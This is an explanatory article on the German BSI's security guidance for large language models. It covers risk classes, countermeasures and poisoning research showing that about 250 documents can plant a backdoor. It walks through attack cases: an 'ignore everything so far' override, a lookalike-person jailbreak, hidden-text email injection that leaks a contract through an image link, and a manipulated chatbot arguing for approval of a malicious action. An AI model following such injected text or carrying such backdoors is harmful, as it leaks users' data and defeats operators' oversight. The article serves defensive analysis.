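# The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) on the security of large language models and generative AI

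## The BSI and its publications on generative AI since 2023

The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI) is Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, based in Bonn. Since May 2023 it has published guidance on generative AI, meaning models that learn patterns from large amounts of data and then produce new text, images or video. Its main report on the subject is *Generative AI Models* by Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, first published in 2023. The third and current version, 2.0 (January 2025), lists 28 risks (R1 to R28) and 20 countermeasures (M1 to M20). The report is written for companies and public authorities considering using such models, and the BSI advises them to do their own risk analysis first.

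### Mandate and legal force

Under § 1 of the BSI Act, as reproduced in LexMea's *BSI-Gesetz* (2025), the BSI is a higher federal authority within the Interior Ministry's remit and the central national body for information security. The law firm SZA's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2026) reports that the Act in its present form took effect on 6 December 2025, when Germany implemented the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive more than a year late. All three versions of the main report therefore appeared under the older Act.

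The government's bill, which the Bundestag printed in 2025, lists 29 tasks for the BSI in § 3, from defending federal IT and certifying products to supporting the police. None of them mentions AI. The guidance on generative AI fits best under task 20, which is to advise, inform and warn federal bodies, manufacturers, distributors and users. Parliament added the German states to these recipients before it passed the law.

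The main report is not binding. § 13 of the Act allows the BSI to recommend security measures but does not oblige anyone to follow them. Under § 44, in the version parliament passed on 13 November 2025 (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie*, 2025), the federal administration must meet the minimum requirements in IT-Grundschutz (the BSI's general security standards and its compendium of baseline safeguards) and in the BSI's minimum standards for federal IT. The main report is part of neither. A federal ministry that sets up a chatbot must therefore meet these general requirements, but the report's 20 countermeasures are only advice. § 44 does not apply to companies or to state and municipal authorities.

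A formal product warning is a stronger measure, though it does not bind users either. The BSI may publicly name a product and its manufacturer if it has sufficient evidence of a danger to IT security. According to *Warnings concerning vulnerabilities in information technology products and services*, which still cites the old § 7 as the legal basis, the BSI does this when a manufacturer has failed to act on a vulnerability, has done too little or has acted too late. It normally contacts the manufacturer first and sets a deadline. A warning creates pressure through publicity, while binding orders have their own legal basis. For example, § 17 lets the BSI order a provider of digital services to fix inadequate safeguards that seriously endanger the systems of many users, and a provider that disobeys risks a fine.

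### The BSI's AI staff

The BSI set up a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence in 2019, well before chatbots became popular. According to the agency's page *Artificial Intelligence*, it did so because security standards for conventional IT do not carry over directly to AI systems, so auditors lack criteria and tools for testing them. The centre coordinates work on such criteria and is the federal government's contact point for AI questions.

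The BSI added a location on the university campus in Saarbrücken, near the French border, on 14 June 2021. It announced in *Saarbrücken Office* that it planned 30 jobs there, with a focus on AI. In August of that year the mathematician Raphael Zimmer began to build up a unit for security in AI, according to the biographical note beside Zimmer's *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüssel für mehr Cybersicherheit in der Digitalisierung*. Version 2.0 lists Zimmer as one of its 18 authors. By November 2025 the office had about 30 staff and two AI units, one for the security of AI and one for assessment methods and digital consumer protection. These figures come from a talk by a BSI official, Kühn (2025), *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*. The group is small for such a large subject, which may help explain why much of the BSI's AI work takes the form of joint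 papers.

### Language models, prompts and retrieval

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in response. Developers first train it on a large body of text, which gives it a general command of language, and then fine-tune it for particular tasks. The model estimates which characters or words are likely to come next and builds its output from those probabilities.

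In most products, the model receives more than the user's words. The provider usually places a system prompt before them, which sets, for instance, the language of the answers or the role the model should play. Many products also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a knowledge base, such as a collection of statutes or company guidelines, for documents relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. This makes the model less likely to make up an answer. In a helpdesk chatbot, the model may thus receive the company's instructions, two pages of a manual and the customer's question as one stretch of text. This is a security risk because, according to Alt and colleagues, LLMs interpret all input in the same way and do not separate instructions from other text. The model can therefore follow a sentence in the manual as if it were an instruction.

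### Three versions of the main report

The first version, *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* ("large AI language models") (BSI, 2023), came out in German on 3 May 2023 and in English on 15 May. It covered only large language models. The BSI's magazine announced it as a position paper (BSI, 2023), and later in May the agency referred a Bundestag committee to it.

The BSI published version 1.1 in German on 27 March 2024, as *Generative KI-Modelle*, and in English on 4 April, as *Generative AI Models* by Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024). Despite the broader title, the text still covered only LLMs, but the BSI had restructured it so that it could be expanded later. The most useful change was to gather all the countermeasures into one chapter, with a table that matches them to risks, because many of them work against several risks at once. The BSI also added graphics that show when in a model's life cycle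 each risk can arise and each measure has to be taken.

Version 2.0, dated 17 January 2025, expanded the coverage to image and video generators. Each risk now has a general description, with separate notes for text, image or video where they differ. The BSI also reordered the risks to follow the life cycle of a model, and merged or revised some of them. An R number in an article from 2024 may therefore refer to a different risk now, so version 2.0 includes a conversion table.

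The BSI promises continuous updates on the web page for version 2.0, *Generative AI Models* (BSI, 2025), and names audio generators as a possible next subject. Its website shows no later version. The text that German organisations consult at the end of 2026 therefore describes models from almost two years ago, and parts of it are out of date. Under R14, on malware, Alt and colleagues saw no evidence that LLMs had noticeably increased the amount of malicious software, and argued that generative AI could hardly make up for an attacker's lack of expertise. That judgement about the models of January 2025 is a poor guide to current ones, which are much better at programming.

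The BSI has meanwhile covered newer or narrower subjects in separate texts, several of them with foreign partners. Kühn presented most of the joint papers in his talk. The main items are:

- **2023:** guidelines for developing secure AI systems, under the lead of the British and American cybersecurity agencies (NCSC and CISA); in July, a BSI warning about indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email reach the model.
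- **2024:** a paper on how organisations can use AI securely, under Australian lead; recommendations on AI coding assistants, with the French agency ANSSI; a BSI report on how AI changes the threat landscape.
- **2025:** an analysis of cyber risks in AI systems and their supply chains, under the lead of ANSSI; principles for bringing AI into industrial IT; a catalogue of criteria for generative AI in public administration, which the security company usd describes in *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*; in November, a guide to evasion attacks on LLMs.
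- **By November 2025:** design principles for LLM-based systems on the "zero trust" model, which advise against running such systems without human oversight; a paper with the other G7 countries on inventories of the components in an AI system.
- **August 2026:** a warning about AI agents, which the trade publication Security-Insider reported under a headline about faithfulness to a goal becoming a security risk.

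### How version 2.0 is built

Version 2.0 begins with the opportunities of generative AI, including several for defenders, such as searching code for vulnerabilities or filtering out phishing emails. It then covers risks and countermeasures, which a further chapter maps to each other and assigns to four groups of people.

The BSI defines users as people who are or could be exposed to an IT security risk when they use a product or service. Attackers deliberately try to disrupt an IT system or to get information, actions or resources out of it that are not meant for them. Operators are the people or organisations with influence over how a facility runs. The definition of a developer is wider than everyday usage and includes anyone who fine-tunes a model or configures it for a specific purpose, for example by giving a chatbot its own instructions. A company that rents a model from a large provider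 and writes a system prompt for it is therefore a developer, and the advice to developers applies to it.

The BSI does not claim that its list of risks is complete, and particular applications may carry others. Even an organisation that puts every countermeasure in place may be left with residual risks. Some of these stem from the nature of the models, and removing them would also limit what the models can do. The agency also makes no statement on data protection in the legal sense, so a company that has worked through the whole report still has to carry out its data protection review. The report has a long section on "privacy attacks", but this is the standard research term for attacks that reconstruct sensitive training data, and the BSI points out that such data may just as well be a trade secret as information about a person.

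The 28 risks fall into three classes according to their origin.

| Class | Risks | What belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Proper use | R1 to R9 | Dependence on the provider, loss of confidential input, invented or biased answers, insecure generated code, excessive trust in outputs |
| Misuse | R10 to R16 | Fake content, impersonation, re-identification of people in anonymised data, help with malware |
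| Attacks | R17 to R28 | Poisoning attacks (R17 to R21), privacy attacks (R22 to R25), evasion attacks (R26 to R28) |

The BSI distinguishes misuse from attacks by what happens to the model, so its misuse class includes much that many readers would call attacks. If a fraudster has an LLM write a phishing email, the model generates text as its makers intended, and its abilities don't change. Alt and colleagues therefore treat this as exploitation of the model, not as an attack on AI in the sense of IT security. The fraudster is attacking a person or a computer system and using the model as a tool.

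In one of the report's examples, given for R15, an attacker looks up common unsolved programming problems and asks an LLM which software packages would solve them. The model recommends a package that does not exist. The attacker then writes a malicious package, gives it the invented name and uploads it to a public library. Later, a developer with the same problem asks the same model, gets the same recommendation and installs the malware. The attack relies on the model's tendency to invent plausible package names and repeat them, so the attacker does not need to alter the model or bypass its safeguards.

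The distinction helps an organisation decide where to look for a remedy. Protecting its own model does nothing against a phishing email that a stranger wrote with a different one. But the classes overlap in some cases. In R16, an attacker phrases a request so that an LLM writes harmful code, which an application then automatically runs on its own server. The BSI classifies this as misuse but adds that it often occurs together with prompt injection, which it classifies as an attack.

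Attacks and proper use overlap in a similar way. R3, a proper-use risk, includes the case where an LLM summarising a web page carries out an instruction in the text that was written without harmful intent. If someone had planted the same sentence on purpose, the BSI would count the case as an evasion attack. The model makes the same mistake both times, and only the intention behind the text differs. An organisation that sorts its risks by these classes could analyse one technical fault twice, or assume that it needs no protection because nobody has a motive to attack it.

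## How the BSI defines poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

The 12 attack risks in version 2.0 of the main report fall into three families. In a poisoning attack (R17 to R21), the attacker tampers with a model, or with the data and components it depends on, so the fault is already there when a user types a question. In an evasion attack (R26 to R28), the attacker changes only the input to a finished model. In a privacy attack (R22 to R25), the attacker extracts information, such as training data or other people's chats. Prompt injection is an evasion attack in which text given to the model overrides the instructions it was meant to follow.

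### Five routes to a poisoned model

Alt and colleagues define poisoning as an attack intended to make a model malfunction or perform worse. They sort the risks by the route the attacker takes because the consequences vary widely.

The most obvious route is the training data (R17). Developers collect much of it automatically from the internet, sometimes without checking thoroughly whether anyone has altered it. An attacker can hack a website, trick someone into handing over login details, redirect traffic during the download, or publish new pages for the crawler to find. A temporary change may be enough. Manipulated tools for improving the data, such as translation programs or grammar checkers, can also contaminate originally harmless texts.

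An attacker can use the other four routes without access to the training corpus. One is to plant false documents in the knowledge base of a RAG system, so that it gives a prepared wrong answer to a particular question (R18). The other three involve models that developers download from public repositories. Someone may have altered the weights of such a model (the numbers it learned in training), hidden code in the file, or retrained the model on harmful data before passing it on (R19).

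R20 concerns evaluation models, which score a model's answers during fine-tuning to bring it closer to human values. An attacker can tamper with a ready-made evaluation model or, where a provider builds one from user ratings, submit many false ratings. R21 covers software that rewrites the user's input before the model receives it. For example, image generators often use a language model to improve the user's description. If an attacker manipulates this language model to add a brand name to every request, the brand appears in all the pictures, although the image generator is unchanged.

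R18 and R21, both new in version 2.0, broaden the meaning of poisoning. In both cases, the main model's weights are unchanged and the fault is in another component. Poisoning in the BSI's sense can therefore affect the whole system, so a company that has checked only where its model came from has addressed only part of the problem.

A poisoned model may perform badly, but it may also carry a backdoor. To create one, the attacker trains the model to give a chosen response when a trigger, such as a certain word, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model behaves as before. The BSI had already described such attacks in *AI security concerns in a nutshell* (2023), an introduction for developers. Backdoors are hard to find by testing because testers see the fault only if they enter the trigger or recreate the right circumstances.

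### How many poisoned documents are enough

According to Alt and colleagues, LLMs are particularly vulnerable to poisoning because developers train them on such large volumes of text. But more text also means more clean text, which might dilute the poisoned text. Earlier research assumed that an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. That is an unrealistic amount for a large model, so on this assumption its size would protect it.

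In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published a test of the assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger models received far more clean text. For the two smallest sizes, the team also tried half and double that amount. It mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

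Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the output rose. At an increase of 50, the text was already visibly degraded.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with increases of more than 200 by the end of training, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (0.00016%). If the attack had required 0.1% of the tokens, an attacker would have had to place about 600 times as much text.

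Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the manipulated model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard benchmarks, which supports the BSI's warning about testing.

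The study supports the BSI's conclusion but changes the reasoning behind it. An attack needed about the same number of documents whatever the size of the training set, so size alone did not make the models more or less vulnerable. The danger grows because a bigger crawl takes in more pages that an attacker can write or alter.

It is less certain how far this applies to commercial products. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, whereas Alt and colleagues say LLMs can have up to a trillion. Gibberish is also a crude effect, and subtler behaviour might take more documents. Most importantly, the team did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English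 to German. The study therefore shows that 250 documents can compromise raw models of the sizes tested, but not that they can compromise a finished chatbot.

### Privacy attacks

Attackers can use targeted inputs to reconstruct texts from the training data, even some that occurred there only once, or to find out whether a certain document was part of it (R22). R23 concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers into which software converts texts to process and search them. An attacker with enough matching pairs of text and embedding can train a model to turn a stolen database of embeddings back into words, even though the numbers look unreadable. In model theft (R24), someone might have an expensive model summarise many texts and then train a cheaper copy on the results. R25 covers the extraction of system prompts, other users' conversations and the contents of a knowledge base. Attackers often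 combine these attacks with evasion. A stolen system prompt or a copied model helps them prepare an evasion attack, and they frequently use indirect prompt injection to obtain chat histories.

### Evasion and the missing line between data and instructions

An evasion attack can start with very small changes to the input, such as deliberate spelling mistakes, a "$" in place of an "S", rare synonyms or a string of nonsense, which the attacker refines until the model responds the way they want. If the model also accepts images, the attacker can alter the picture slightly or put written instructions in it, such as on a T-shirt or in a single frame of a video. Some attackers split the manipulation between a text and an image that are each harmless on their own, so that filters miss it.

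Some evasion attacks contain no instruction. R27 describes a platform that uses an LLM to detect hate speech. A user rewords a hateful post until the model no longer flags it, though human readers still understand it. This works because LLMs react strongly to minor changes in wording.

Under R3, the BSI attributes prompt injection to a different cause, the failure of LLMs to separate instructions from other text. Databases once had a related problem that was easier to solve. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, gives the example of a search for a restaurant by name. Quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. The apostrophe in "Fred's Pizza" looks like the closing mark, so the database would read the rest as part of a command, and an attacker can exploit this by typing a quotation mark on purpose. Programmers prevent this by "escaping" the character,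 which means marking it as part of the name. LLMs have no equivalent, because no punctuation mark can force them to treat a sentence only as content.

### Direct injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt manipulation (R26), the user is the attacker. In the BSI's example, a chatbot's manufacturer places a rule before every message that the model may only produce harmless output that it is convinced is factually correct. A user asks for an article claiming that, according to scientific studies, domestic cats are dogs, and the chatbot declines. The user then tells the chatbot to ignore everything so far and do whatever it wants, and repeats the request. The model receives the manufacturer's rule, the order to ignore it and the request as a single text, and it writes the article.

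The BSI calls this a prompt injection because the rule was in the system prompt. It uses the term jailbreaking when the developer has built the safeguard into the model itself by fine-tuning. Its example is an image generator fine-tuned to refuse to show the health secretary smoking. The user then asks for a photo of "my brother Tom" smoking and adds that Tom looks exactly like the health secretary, and the generator produces the image.

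The label thus depends on where the safeguard sits, not on the kind of trick. In the cat example in version 1.1, Alt and colleagues had the user pose as an English teacher who needed a fictional article for a translation exercise. This cover story is much like the one about brother Tom, but they called it a prompt injection. Version 1.1 also used "prompt injection" for getting round rules that a model had learned from human feedback, which would now be called jailbreaking.

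The newer distinction is useful to an operator, who can rewrite a system prompt but usually depends on the model's maker for better training. It is harder to apply from outside, because a chatbot may have both kinds of safeguard and a user who gets a refusal can't easily tell which one caused it. One message may also defeat both.

### Indirect injection and the warning of July 2023

In an indirect prompt injection (R28), the user is typically the victim. The attacker puts an instruction into a web page, email or document and waits for someone's LLM to process it. In the BSI's example, a software engineer sells a mobile game called MakeMeRich and uploads a 20-page datasheet about it to a gaming forum's database. The engineer has put an instruction in the middle of the document, where hardly anyone reads, to tell interested users that the game is uniquely exciting and unbeatably cheap. When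 some teenagers ask an LLM to search the forum for a new game, it recommends MakeMeRich, although similar games are available for free.

The research behind the concept came from Saarbrücken. In mid-February 2023, Kai Greshake and Christoph Endres of the local company sequire technology took a hypothesis about security holes in LLM applications to CISPA, a research centre for information security. Koltermann (2023), in *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation between CISPA researchers*, reports that the group ran and wrote up its first experiments within a week.

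Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing, as Greshake and colleagues (2023) point out in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that text on a web page, even if invisible to the user, could steer Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat when the user had it read the page. An attacker can also email the instruction to an assistant that processes the inbox, or get users to copy and paste it themselves. The consequences they describe include data theft, fraud, biased summaries and a kind of computer worm, in which an email assistant reads an infected message and sends it on to others. The evidence consists of individual demonstrations, some on test applications the group built, and shows that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

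According to CISPA, these findings prompted the first version of the main report in May 2023, which already covered the attack. On 18 July the BSI issued a separate warning, translated as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023). It said that more and more working demonstrations were appearing online and that companies were quickly building LLMs into their products. Plugins now let chatbots read web pages and use mailboxes and programming environments.

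The attacks listed in the warning are all based on actual demonstrations, some of which the BSI had reproduced. A manipulated chatbot could distort a summary, make legally questionable statements, urge the user to open a malicious link or ask for credit card details. If it could load external images, it could use them to leak the chat history. With further plugins, it could read out recent emails or publish private source code. In the most serious case, an attacker could use an autonomous agent to break out of its isolated environment and take full control of the computer. Users can rarely spot the manipulation by checking the source, because the instruction may be in font size zero or in code, or the web server may send chatbots a different page from the one people see.

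The BSI called the weakness intrinsic because it follows from how the technology works. People use language both to inform and to give orders, and LLMs bring this ambiguity into IT. The same property makes the models useful. An update can correct a programming error, but the BSI knew of no reliable and lasting remedy for this weakness that would not significantly restrict what the models can do. In November 2025, the BSI still wrote in its guide to evasion attacks that there was "no single bullet proof solution", according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

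The advice therefore aimed mainly at limiting the damage. Anyone building an LLM into an application should carry out a systematic risk analysis that explicitly includes indirect prompt injection. They can exclude insecure sources, or have a person check and approve critical actions first. They can also restrict the model to reversible actions, or have it carry out actions in a separate environment, and they should give it only the plugins it needs. Filters stop known attacks but are less effective against variations. The BSI also recommended simulated attacks to assess the risk in each case.

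The BSI warned that human approval can fail because a manipulated chatbot may argue convincingly for authorising a malicious action. It therefore wanted users and developers to know about the problem, and admitted that no established best practices existed yet.

### Changing terms and borderline cases

Version 1.0 of the BSI's main report called evasion attacks "adversarial attacks". Version 1.1 dropped this term because it tends to mean AI-specific attacks in general, and adopted "evasion attack" from *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST. *Security of AI-Systems* (BSI, 2022), a study of neural networks, had already distinguished evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, so the BSI was returning to its own earlier usage.

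NIST approved a new edition, by Vassilev and colleagues (2025), two months after version 2.0 came out. According to the OECD's summary, it lists evasion under predictive AI and prompt injection separately under generative AI, but NIST itself still names evasion for both. The best search term for R26 or R28 in American texts is "prompt injection". Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), however, describes prompt injections as putting harmful data into a model's "learning pool". The BSI would call this poisoning, and the difference matters in practice because cleaning the training data does not protect a model from an instruction on a web page.

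In version 2.0, the BSI also began sorting evasion attacks by scenario instead of by type of manipulation. Version 1.1 had one risk each for small perturbations, prompt injections and indirect prompt injections. Now, misspelling a word to make a chatbot produce banned content belongs to R26, and misspelling it to get a post past a moderation filter belongs to R27. This suits a risk analysis better, since a company knows whether it runs a chatbot or a filter but can't foresee every manipulation.

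The November 2025 guide uses another scheme. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), it describes attacks by several features, including the attacker's objective, the mechanism and the point of entry. A company that has organised its risk analysis by R numbers will have to match the two schemes itself.

Even with settled terms, knowledge poisoning (R18) and indirect prompt injection (R28) can be hard to tell apart because they can take exactly the same route. The MakeMeRich datasheet is an injection because it contains an instruction to inform users. If the same sentence merely asserted that the game was the most exciting on the market, planting it in the database would look more like knowledge poisoning. The teenagers would get the same bad recommendation, but an operator who searches documents only for hidden commands would miss the false claim.

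Remote code execution (R16) is another borderline case, because the BSI counts it as misuse although it often involves prompt injection. In the BSI's example, a web application lets users enter mathematical problems, has an LLM write code to solve them and runs that code. An attacker words the input so that the LLM writes code that encrypts a connected database. If the system prompt restricts the model to writing code for mathematical problems, the attacker has to override that restriction, which is a direct prompt injection under R26. The operator loses the database however the attack is classified, so R16 belongs in any analysis of prompt injection. According to SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* (2024), the January 2024 edition of NIST's guide put writing malware under "abuse" and treated prompt injection as one of the techniques for it.

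The BSI limits R28 to models that produce text. Indirect injection can in principle affect image and video generators too, but in January 2025 Alt and colleagues knew of no realistic scenario in which the resulting image or video would do harm. R28 still covers models that answer in text but can pick up an instruction from a picture they analyse. Exempting image generators looks doubtful for products in which a language model writes the image generator's prompt. If that language model reads web pages first, a hidden instruction could make the picture include a brand or show a real person in a compromising situation, even though the user asked for neither.

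## The recommended countermeasures and what they leave uncovered

The 20 countermeasures in version 2.0 of the BSI's main report follow the life cycle of a model, from choosing it (M1) to checking its output (M20). The BSI names who has to act on each one. Developers have a part in 14, operators in 13 and users in nine. In practice, who can do what also depends on contracts and how the model is run. A company that rents a finished model, for example, can't inspect the training data and has to ask the provider. The report lists suitable questions under M1, including which residual risks remain.

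The BSI uses "should" when it strongly advises a step or something comparable, and "can" for optional additions. The distinction matters most in M17, on the rights of LLM applications. Users and operators should restrict these rights to the necessary minimum, but a confirmation button for critical actions is optional. Detailed logging (M19) is optional too.

The 20 listed measures supplement ordinary IT security, which can cover some risks they don't address. Alt and colleagues mention access controls, cryptographic signatures and an isolated training environment, and refer readers to IT-Grundschutz and two BSI catalogues, C5 for cloud services and AIC4 for AI services in the cloud.

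A table matches each measure to the risks it makes less likely or less damaging. The BSI marks M1 for 27 of the 28 risks and testing (M11) for 25, but it doesn't indicate how much any measure helps, and it acknowledges that the matches are not always clear-cut. Some measures also create new risks. With RAG (M14), for instance, attackers can poison the knowledge base.

### Protecting training data and model files

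Most of the work against poisoned training data falls to developers. They should record the source of all data and which version of the model it went into, so that they can trace a fault later (M4). To keep manipulated data out, they should assess how credible each source is and use digitally signed datasets where possible (M5). When they collect data from public websites, they can vary the timing or randomise the order. The crawler would then probably miss a change that an attacker makes for only an hour, and a change left online for longer is more likely to be discovered.

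Under M5, developers who download models should also avoid file formats such as Pickle, which can run hidden code when someone loads the file, and use alternatives such as Safetensors. A safer format does not protect against altered weights, which look like any other numbers. A signature does not fully solve this either, because it proves only that nobody has changed the data since the publisher signed them, and the data may have been poisoned before then.

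The BSI also recommends that developers draw on diverse sources to limit the influence of a single attacker. Experiments by Souly and colleagues, published nine months after version 2.0, cast doubt on part of this reasoning, since about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model regardless of how much clean text the training data contained. A wider mix of sources helps if it reduces how many documents one attacker can place.

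### An email assistant and indirect prompt injection

Suppose an office assistant based on an LLM reads incoming email, searches the mailbox and sends replies. An attacker sends it an email with hidden instructions, written in white text on a white background, to forward the latest contract to an outside address. This evasion attack is an indirect prompt injection (R28), and the BSI lists twelve measures against it: M1, M2, M8, M9, M11, M12, M13, M15, M16, M17, M19 and M20.

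The BSI recommends that operators and developers filter out manipulative inputs where they can (M12), for example with a classifier trained to tell them from harmless ones. Software can also search for hidden characters and invisible text, which might catch this attack. But the attacker could instead make the request openly, in the tone of a normal business email. Many legitimate emails ask for documents, so a filter strict enough to stop such a request would also disrupt ordinary work.

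Another suggestion under M12 is to enclose inputs in random characters or special HTML tags, which helps the model distinguish the user's instructions from injected ones. An attacker can't easily fake the end of a passage enclosed in random characters. But these markers can't force the model to ignore instructions placed between them.

Developers can also make the model itself more resistant. In adversarial training (M9), they fine-tune it on pairs of harmful inputs and harmless outputs. Some methods alter the input's numerical representation instead of its words, because this makes harmful variants easier to calculate. Fine-tuning on human ratings (M8) can also help. No training set covers every wording an attacker might try. Alt and colleagues say only that robustness makes prompt injections more difficult.

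If the injection works, the assistant may be able to leak the contract without sending an email. It could write a link to an external image and put the contract's text in the web address. When the image loads on the user's screen, the text goes to the attacker's server. To prevent this, developers and operators should stop programs from interpreting Markdown (the simple markup used for such links) or JavaScript in the output (M13). Filters that look for confidential content are easier to get round, because the attacker can tell the model to encode the text first.

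Restricting the assistant's rights (M17) can work even if nobody recognises the attack. An assistant that can only write drafts can't forward the contract, whatever it reads, but the user has to send every reply. If the assistant does need permission to send, the operator can require the user's confirmation and show the passage that triggered the action. The user would then see a stranger's request for the contract, which is a better warning than a bare "Send?" button. But the software has to find the right passage, which is a task for explainability methods (M2). According to Alt and colleagues, the validity of one group of these methods, those based on the model's attention weights, is disputed. Users who confirm dozens of messages a day may also stop reading them.

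Under human review (M20), users should check outputs with potentially critical consequences before using them further. This protects against a bad draft but comes too late for an email that has already gone out. Logging (M19) helps mainly afterwards. It lets the operator trace internal calls, plugins and the flow of information from the original input. Automated monitoring can then trigger countermeasures, but in the example the contract may have left the company by then.

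Tests (M11) should cover the whole system with all its interfaces, since a test of the model alone would not show that the assistant can send mail. The BSI wants organisations to test periodically and again when new attack methods appear, and to consider red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Limits on access (M15) help less here because they restrict who may use the model and how often, and this attacker needs only an email address, not an account. M1 and M16 help indirectly, through the choice of product and staff awareness of the danger.

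In the summary of version 2.0, the BSI writes that injections are especially dangerous when the model processes insecure sources, has access to sensitive information, and has a channel through which information can leak out. Slides on the website of the Deutscher Landkreistag, the association of Germany's rural districts, call these three conditions the "lethal trifecta". The email assistant meets all three. Denying it access to the contracts folder would protect the contracts even if every filter failed, so it is odd that the BSI does not mark M18, on the prudent handling of sensitive data, as a countermeasure for R28.

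Removing one of the three conditions does not prevent every kind of harm. In an example on the same slides, a building application contains an instruction to approve it immediately and without conditions, and the result is "approved". The authority has made a wrong decision even though no data has leaked. Preventing this depends on whether an official still examines the application.

### Only four measures against knowledge poisoning

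The BSI lists only M1, M2, M9 and M11 as countermeasures against knowledge poisoning (R18). An attacker could get a document with false bank details for a supplier into an assistant's knowledge base. Filters for malicious commands would miss it because it contains none. If the assistant shows its source (M2), the user sees a company document that confirms the wrong account number. A test would reveal the error only if someone asks about this supplier and knows the correct number.

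An organisation can do more about R18 than apply these four marked countermeasures. The BSI marks M5 for the other four poisoning risks but not for R18, although checking the origin of documents makes as much sense for a knowledge base as for training data. It also leaves out M20, even though comparing the account number with an old invoice would expose the fraud.

The most obvious protection is to control who may add or change documents, which is ordinary IT security. Under M14, Alt and colleagues discuss access rights mainly in terms of who may see which information. They sensibly warn against enforcing these rights through written instructions to the model, because attackers can override them. An operator who followed only the table and M14 could still overlook write access.

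### The November 2025 guide to evasion attacks

The BSI's guide *Evasion Attacks on LLMs: Countermeasures in Practice* gives more technical advice. It is for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that run a pre-trained model such as OpenAI's GPT, according to the announcement quoted by Paganini (2025) in *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*. The BSI says only that the measures can make attacks harder or reduce the damage.

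Deutscher Präventionstag reports that the guide considers an attack's disguise, the component it targets and the attacker's position, as well as its objective, mechanism and point of entry. *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a summary by Hussain on the blog of the IT company ayedo, divides the mechanisms into two groups. Some attacks use coherent text, such as role play or gradual persuasion over several messages. Others use text that makes no sense to a human reader, such as encoded commands or a carefully constructed string of seemingly random characters. In these terms, the email to the office assistant is a coherent attack by an outsider, disguised by its font colour and aimed at stealing data.

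Many of the countermeasures also appear in version 2.0, including filters before and after the model, adversarial training and minimal rights. The design patterns are new. They are ways of building the application so that a successful injection has less effect. Hussain names two:

- **Dual LLM:** One model has the privileges, and a second, quarantined model processes untrusted data. In the office assistant, the quarantined model would read the emails but have no means of sending any.
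- **Plan-then-execute:** The application breaks a task down into steps that it can verify. If the plan for summarising the inbox contains no step for sending mail, a sentence in an email should not be able to add one.

Neither pattern makes the content trustworthy. The quarantined model can still return a false summary, and an injected instruction can still change the wording of a reply that the plan allows.

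A checklist covers the subject step by step, and use cases show how to build the measures into a system. The BSI suggests a baseline of three measures. Privilege minimisation lets the LLM trigger only the actions the application needs. Structured prompts separate system instructions from user data. The third measure is "Labels and Reasoning of Data and Action", which Hussain explains as labelling the LLM's output, for example with watermarks, and making the basis of its decisions traceable. The name could also refer to labels on incoming data, which would be more useful against injections than watermarks on the output.

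The BSI compiled the guide from public sources and checked that the measures already exist in tools or software libraries. But a measure's availability is not evidence of how many attacks it stops.

### Advice without a ranking or measured effects

The BSI acknowledges that its advice has limits. It called indirect prompt injection an "intrinsic vulnerability" in July 2023, and version 2.0 states that nobody can currently prevent such manipulation completely and reliably. Alt and colleagues therefore conclude that organisations should assume a model may reveal to users anything it had access to in training or operation.

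Version 2.0 neither ranks the 20 measures nor quantifies their effect, which is harder to accept. A small authority that wants to introduce an email assistant will find twelve measures marked for R28 but no guidance on which to implement first. The baseline in the November guide partly fills this gap, and it sensibly includes privilege minimisation, which still works when the model has been manipulated.

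The BSI says each organisation needs its own risk analysis, because the relevant risks and the willingness to accept them depend on the application and its users. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's account of the guide, how useful the measures are in practice depends strongly on the individual case and on limits on technical, human, financial and other resources. Those responsible should also do their own research to keep up with new attacks.

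This is convincing for setting priorities. An assistant that only summarises public web pages needs less protection than one with access to a mailbox, and only the organisation knows which it has. It is less convincing for judging how well the measures work. How often a model obeys an order inside a structured prompt is a technical question that a municipal IT department can hardly answer on its own. Without an answer, it can't tell how much risk remains once the measure is in place, which the risk analysis is supposed to establish.

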